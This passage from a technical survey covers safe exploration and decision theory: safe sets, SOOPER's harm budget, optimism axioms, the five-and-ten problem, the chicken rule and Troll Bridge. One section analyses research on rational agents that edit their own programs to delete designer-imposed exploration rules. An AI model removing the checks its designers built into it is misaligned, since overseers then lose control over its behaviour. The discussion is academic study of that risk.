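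The theorem can require an extreme $\beta$. If the bleak environment has a prior probability of one in a million, $\beta$ must be 0.99999999 to keep the risk of causing the event below 1%. The calculation is also intractable unless the class of environments is very simple. Finally, the agent avoids every unprecedented event in the class, including good ones, unless the mentor causes it first.

### Exploring inside a safe set

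Engineers often know more about danger than these general agents do. A rover's operators know roughly how steep a slope it can climb, and that the ground a metre away is probably at a similar height. An agent with this knowledge can limit its optimistic exploration to places it can show are safe.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, assume that the agent knows where each move leads, but not which states are safe. It starts with a small set of states it knows are safe, and it knows how fast safety can change with distance. For example, if a known state is at least 8 units above the danger threshold and safety changes by at most 2 units per metre, every state within 4 metres is safe. The agent enters a new state only if it can classify the state as safe, reach it from the safe set and return by a safe route.

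The agent uses pessimistic bounds to decide where it may go and optimistic bounds to decide which places are worth visiting. It looks for states where a favorable measurement would let it enlarge the safe set. With high probability, it explores everything it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy, and never enters an unsafe state.

Turchetta and colleagues simulated a rover on a 120 by 70 metre map of real Martian terrain, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater too steep to leave. Their agent explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. An agent that avoided steep climbs but didn't check for a way back soon got stuck. An agent that ignored the slope limit and one that moved at random each attempted an unsafe move. The successful agent used narrower safety margins than the theorem requires in order to explore this much. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in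 reinforcement learning* (2026) also combines a pessimistic safe set, an optimistic one and a check for a way back.

The agent gives up everything beyond the safe region. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) notes that no safe explorer can discover a safe way of acting if every route to it passes through possibly unsafe ones. In the running example with the trap, the safe set contains only the known action. If taking that action teaches the agent nothing about the other one, the agent never tries the other, even when $p$ is 0.99.

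*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) replaces the safe starting region with a safe but mediocre policy, which might come from a simulator. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, has a budget for total harm. At each step, it adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if it takes its intended action and then follows the safe policy. It takes the action if the sum is within the budget and otherwise switches to the safe policy. With a budget of 10 and 4 already used, it takes the action if the estimate is 5 and switches if it is 7.

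SOOPER plans its policy optimistically, with a bonus for uncertain places. In its planning model, a run ends as soon as the safe policy would take over, and the agent then receives only a pessimistic estimate of that policy's reward. This gives the agent a reason to find safe routes with more reward. Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode with high probability, while its average regret per episode goes to zero. On a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the safe policy's reward and stayed within the budget throughout.

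The budget limits expected harm, so a single run can still end in disaster. The method also relies on the agent restarting from a new initial state after each episode. Wendl and colleagues leave open how to extend it to an agent that learns in one continuous run, where a trap is permanent.

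## Should a rational agent be forced to test actions it expects to be worse?

Mentors, safe sets and backup policies stop an agent from trying actions it would otherwise try. A designer may also want a rule that makes the agent try an action even though its own calculations favour another. The simplest such rule is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent acts at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$.

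### A rule the agent would delete

The Bayes-optimal policy already takes into account everything a trial could teach the agent, so by the agent's own beliefs, forcing an extra trial can't raise its expected reward and will usually lower it. In the running example with $p = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent expects 5 units if it never tries the untested action. If a designer forces it to try that action with 1% probability each round until it has tried it once, its expected reward falls to about 4.98.

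The loss is small, but an agent that could edit its own program would have a reason to delete the rule. *Musings on Exploration* predicts that any agent with an exploration step would eventually do so. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analyse such edits in a model where each action also selects the agent's next policy. They consider an agent that predicts how an edit would change its later behaviour and judges the result by its current goals. If its first policy is optimal, every policy it switches to will also choose optimally by its original goals. The drawback, they note, is that such an agent may turn itself into one that doesn't explore, because epsilon-exploration and Thompson sampling typically lower expected reward.

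An agent that ignores how edits affect its later choices has no reason to delete the rule, but it also has no reason to avoid edits that would ruin it.

The argument for deleting forced trials relies on the agent's beliefs, which the designer may not share. For example, a designer who thinks the untested action has a 10% chance of being good expects a trial to increase total reward, while the agent expects it to reduce total reward. If the designer is confident in the 10%, the simplest remedy is to put that number in the agent's prior. A forced trial makes more sense if the designer distrusts the prior but doesn't know what should replace it, or wants a guarantee that holds in every environment.

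### Agents that cannot plan the whole run

The argument also assumes that the agent can compute the Bayes-optimal policy, which is rarely possible. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, discuss an approximation of AIXI that plans by simulating possible futures. With a discount factor of 0.99999, roughly the next 100,000 steps matter, far too many to simulate before every move. The agent therefore simulates only to the end of the current game of Pac-Man, although it will play 1,000 games. This planning ignores the value of learning something now for use in later games, so the agent's designers added random exploratory moves.

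In the running example, with $p = 0.01$ and 1,000 rounds left, an immediate trial adds about 4.5 units of expected reward. An agent that plans only 20 rounds ahead tries the action only if $p$ exceeds 1/21, so it never does and loses that gain. Forcing the trial recovers the gain without contradicting the agent's beliefs, since the agent would have chosen the trial itself if it could have planned further ahead.

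### Axioms that permit optimism

Sunehag and Hutter ask what rationality requires of an agent that can keep only a few hypotheses and plans over a short horizon. They start with bets, each of which specifies a payoff for every possible outcome. Their strict axioms say that the agent:

- accepts or rejects every bet, or is willing to do either;
- accepts a bet exactly when it rejects the opposite bet, in which gains and losses are swapped;
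- accepts any sum or positive multiple of bets it accepts;
- accepts, and never rejects, a bet that is certain to win.

An agent that obeys these axioms provably behaves like a Bayesian, acting as if it had a single probability distribution and judged bets by their expected payoff.

The looser axioms let the agent accept both sides of a bet, though it still can't reject both. Sums and multiples of rejected bets must also be rejected bets, and the agent must reject a certain loss. Such an agent behaves as if it had a set of distributions and accepted any bet with a positive expected payoff under at least one of them. When it chooses a policy instead of a bet, it picks

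$$\pi^\circ \in \arg\max_\pi \max_{\xi \in \Xi} V^\pi_\xi,$$

where $\Xi$ is its set of hypotheses and $V^\pi_\xi$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ if $\xi$ is correct. This is optimism.

The usual objection to accepting both sides of a bet is that the agent can be led into a guaranteed loss. Suppose its distributions give the untested action anything from a 5% to a 60% chance of being good. One bet pays 0.4 if the action is good and loses 0.5 if it is bad, and another pays 0.4 if the action is bad and loses 0.5 if it is good. The first has a positive expected payoff at 60% and the second at 5%, so the agent accepts both and loses 0.1 whether the action is good or bad.

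Sunehag and Hutter reply that an exploring agent takes one bet at a time and sees an outcome only if it accepts the bet. What it learns early can raise its later earnings. The reply works if the agent sees the first result before deciding on the second bet, as in a bandit, but not if someone can offer both bets before either result is known.

The looser axioms don't justify every kind of exploration. Sunehag and Hutter allow an agent to choose an option whose return lies between 0.2 and 0.85 over one whose return lies between 0.7 and 0.8, even though the first has the lower average under uniform beliefs. But they consider it irrational to choose an option with a return between 0 and 0.3 just because it is uncertain, so they classify BayesExp, which has separate exploration phases, as irrational. Their argument is sound if "return" includes all later benefits of what the agent learns, but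 it fails if "return" means only immediate reward. Russo and Van Roy's action 0 is a counterexample, because it can't be the best action but taking it reveals which action is.

### What the optimist is guaranteed

For a finite set $M$ of deterministic environments that includes the true one, Sunehag and Hutter's agent works as follows.

1. It finds the environment and policy that together promise the highest reward, among environments consistent with everything it has seen.
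2. It follows that policy until an observation contradicts the environment.
3. It discards every contradicted environment and chooses again.

Contradictions must stop eventually, because the set is finite. From then on the agent receives exactly what its chosen environment predicts. That is at least as much as the true environment's optimum, since the true environment was always among the candidates. The agent therefore acts optimally from that point on, even if it still has the wrong environment in mind. Before that point, its value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best achievable on at most

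$$(|M|-1)\,\frac{-\ln(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))}{1-\gamma}$$

steps. With 100 environments, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 4,560 steps.

The bound grows quickly if each environment is a combination of separate facts. Twenty yes-or-no features that never change give about a million environments and a bound of 48 million steps. Sunehag and Hutter reduce the bound by having the agent discard *laws*, each of which predicts part of an observation. Forty laws, two for each feature, describe all million environments, and the bound falls to about 920 steps.

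For random environments, they prove only that the agent's value converges to the best achievable. Sunehag and Hutter's *Optimistic agents are asymptotically optimal* also covers compact classes, which can be infinite. All these results measure performance from the situation the agent has reached, so they don't guarantee that it avoids traps.

Sunehag and Hutter also get an agent that obeys the strict axioms to explore, by giving it an optimistic prior. Their example is a line of six states. The first gives a reward of 0, the next four give −1, and the last gives either +1 or −1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking to the far end is worth about 3.1 if the reward there is +1, and about −6.1 if it is −1 and the agent walks back. An agent that considers the two equally likely stays where it is. If the designer adds to the prior a third environment with a huge reward at the far end, the agent walks there.

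This method largely avoids the self-modification argument. The agent expects to gain by exploring, so it has no reason to delete anything. But the designer has to give it a belief that the designer doesn't hold, and that belief must be strong enough to outweigh what the agent expects to lose by taking the walk.

### Five dollars or ten

So far the agent has had a prediction, right or wrong, for every action, but an agent that reasons about its own program may have no prediction for some actions.

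Suppose an agent can take \$5 or \$10 and wants as much money as possible. It evaluates an action $a$ by conditioning on the event that it takes $a$:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid A = a] = \frac{\sum_u u\,P(U = u,\ A = a)}{P(A = a)}.$$

If the agent is certain that it will take the \$5, then $P(A = 10) = 0$ and the value of taking the \$10 is 0/0. Any number the agent fills in is consistent with its beliefs. If it fills in 0, it takes the \$5, which confirms its prediction about itself and gives it no evidence about the \$10.

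Value of information doesn't help, because the agent computes the value of a trial from what it expects to happen if it makes the trial. If that expectation is arbitrary, so is the value. Bandits and MDPs avoid the problem because their models specify the result of every action separately from the probability that the agent takes it.

If an agent gives an action a small positive probability, its expected reward conditional on that action is well defined but not necessarily sensible. Suppose an agent gives a 1% probability to a poor world, where every action pays 0 and agents like itself always take action B. In the normal world, A pays 0.5 and B pays 1, but such agents take B only once in 10,000 times. Taking B would then raise the probability of the poor world from 1% to 99%. The agent therefore expects a reward of about 0.01 from B and takes A, although before acting it is 99% sure that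 B pays more. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that, for agents that model themselves as part of their environment, any deterministic policy in any environment is a best response under some beliefs, because the agent treats deviating as evidence of a world with low rewards.

An agent that decides by searching for proofs can make the same mistake about the dollars. Suppose it takes the \$5 if it can prove the statement "if I take \$5 I get \$5, and if I take \$10 I get \$0", and otherwise takes the \$10. If it finds a proof, it takes the \$5, so the first half of the statement is true. The second half is also true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By *Löb's theorem*, a formal system that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent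 finds the proof and takes the \$5.

### Exploration steps and the chicken rule

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes the fault in an agent based on *logical induction*. This method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a program will do, by treating them as prices in a market of simple trading programs. Suppose a trader that starts with most of the wealth bets that the agent will get \$5 if it takes the \$5 and nothing if it takes the \$10. The resulting prices make the agent take the \$5. The false bet about the \$10 is void unless the agent takes the \$10, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat the bet in the next round.

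With epsilon-exploration, the agent sometimes takes the \$10, the trader loses its false bets, and the agent learns to take it nearly always. A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested making the market give each action a minimum probability instead. Another replied that the trader would still lose nothing, because a bet counts only if the agent takes the action.

Garrabrant points out that exploration can also mislead an agent, since an action taken at random may have different results from the same action taken predictably. Suppose an agent choosing between \$5 and \$10 also receives \$100 multiplied by the probability a predictor assigns to its taking the \$5, and the predictor can't tell when the agent will explore. An agent that reliably takes the \$5 gets about \$105. When it explores by taking the \$10, the prediction is unchanged and it gets about \$110, so it learns to prefer the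 \$10. Once the predictor learns to expect this, the agent gets little more than \$10.

A comment on *An environment for studying counterfactuals* calls exploration a hack. When asked why almost all bandit algorithms then use it, a commenter answered that there is good reason to explore in a bandit because early rounds provide information for later ones. In a one-off choice, exploration only makes each action's expected result well defined. A Bayesian can accept this distinction and still need a way to make those expectations well defined.

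Proof-based agents use a rule that looks stranger but gives up less reward. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the agent begins by "playing chicken with the universe". If the formal system proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent takes it at once. This would make the proof's conclusion false, so a sound system never produces such a proof and the rule never takes effect. The rule also keeps the agent from proving in advance which action it will reject, which blocks the argument that led it to the \$5. Commenters on Garrabrant's post add that some idealised versions of these agents don't need the rule.

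*Troll Bridge* connects this "chicken rule" to ordinary exploration through a series of similar rules. An agent might take an action when it can prove that it won't, or when it gives the action probability zero or a probability below $\varepsilon$. It might also take the action at random with probability $\varepsilon$. Each rule gives the agent some basis for judging an action it would otherwise never take.

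### Troll Bridge

These rules work against the agent in the problem that gives *Troll Bridge* its name. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying is worth 0, but a troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for a bad reason, in which case the payoff is −10. The post credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An earlier, purely logical form of the problem appears in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*.

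In one version of the troll bridge problem, the agent assigns probability 1 to anything it can prove. Its chicken rule makes it cross if it assigns probability zero to crossing, and it stays if it assigns probability zero to staying. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value. If the agent crosses because of the chicken rule, the troll blows up the bridge.

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10. The expected value of crossing is then −10, which is worse than staying.
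2. If the agent crosses anyway, only the chicken rule can explain it, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff really is −10.
3. A proof that crossing leads to −10 would therefore make that statement true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the statement has a proof.

The agent never crosses, although the bridge would have been safe if the agent had crossed because crossing looked better. It would stay however small the loss from the explosion, even 0.000001, because it is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion.

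Random exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. An exploring agent based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time and collect 10 each time, but it eventually finds the proof and stops crossing.

*Musings on Exploration* argues that this is a poor case against exploration, because a troll can target almost any exploring agent. In its version of the problem, as in the running example, the agent gets 0.5 for staying, 1 for crossing safely and 0 if the bridge explodes. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses despite expecting less than 0.5 from crossing. An agent that starts out 60% confident that the bridge is safe will cross, get 1 and keep crossing. An agent that is only 20% confident but has many rounds left will cross for the value of information, get 0 and conclude that the bridge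 is unsafe. An optimist with a low estimate and a large bonus will do the same. The post calls such an environment unfair because it punishes the experiments an agent needs to learn what its actions cause.

The post suggests that Thompson sampling avoids the problem because it has no separate exploration step. A commenter objected that Thompson sampling still randomises over beliefs, and the author conceded that a troll could punish the agent for crossing whenever crossing isn't its highest-ranked action.

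This reply addresses trolls that punish exploration, but not the original problem. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* points out that an ordinary learner's failure depends on its prior, as with the agents at 60% and 20%. The logical agent refuses to cross whatever its prior. The post proposes an agent that estimates an action's effects separately from its conditional probabilities, so a proof that crossing is bad wouldn't automatically lower the estimate. The second step of the argument would then fail, and the agent could cross. Nobody had built such an agent when the post appeared.

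The paper also rejects forced exploration because of the danger of traps, and favors exploring for the value of information. A hoped-for theorem would show that such an agent explores everything except what it considers too risky.

### Would the agent really remove the step?

*Musings on Exploration* reaches a similar conclusion from a list of actions that nobody should explore, including launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. The post accepts only the value of information as a reason to explore. It adds that the usual decision theory for logical induction can't express this reason, because that theory scores each round separately.

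In the comments, Kosoy replied that algorithms such as Thompson sampling exist because the Bayes-optimal policy is harder to compute. For a finite list of finite MDPs, Thompson sampling takes polynomial time, and Kosoy believed, but wasn't certain, that the Bayes-optimal policy can't be computed in polynomial time. This answers the proposal to replace every exploring algorithm with the Bayes-optimal policy, but it doesn't fully answer the self-modification argument, because an agent may be able to work out that a particular forced trial is a bad bet without computing its whole optimal policy.

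Another reply was that an agent based on logical induction learns mostly from exploration by similar but simpler agents. An agent with a brain of size $10^{1000}$ could simulate one of size $10^{999}$ choosing between \$5 and \$10, and see what happens when it takes each. Few agents would then have to try dangerous actions themselves. The author answered that the standard version still requires infinitely many exploration steps over time, so the agent wouldn't explore any less. Simulation also helps only when the agent can compute the result of an action. A simulation could settle the choice between \$5 and \$10, but not whether an untested drug works.

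A third commenter doubted that an agent would remove the exploration step. If exploration is useful and the agent can recognise this, the agent has a reason to keep the step. This argument is strongest for the chicken rule, which never takes effect in a sound system, and without which the agent might be unable to reason about other actions. It is weaker for random exploration, which does take effect and sometimes loses reward. To keep random exploration, the agent would have to recognise that its future estimates of untried actions will be unreliable, but an ideal Bayesian does not doubt its own updating.

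*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) makes testing part of the definition of rationality. In this theory, a hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward. If it keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards keeps growing. The agent must also not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. An agent that keeps taking \$5 therefore has to test the hypothesis "take the \$10 and get \$10". Those tests always pay \$10, so the agent comes to take the \$10 in nearly every round.

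Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Hypotheses bid for control, and the winner pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one with a bad record can eventually bid again. With one of their example allowances, and rewards between 0 and 1, the first hypothesis on the list receives about 14 units over a million rounds, enough to promise the maximum reward for a worthless action 14 times. The total allowance grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as does the number of times UCB1 tries an inferior arm.

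The agent doesn't need to randomise, and Oesterheld and colleagues think a requirement to do so would be an implausible part of rationality. The self-modification argument is also weaker here, because the agent doesn't choose its tests by comparing expected rewards under a prior. But the theory covers only maximising reward in the current round, so it doesn't account for traps.
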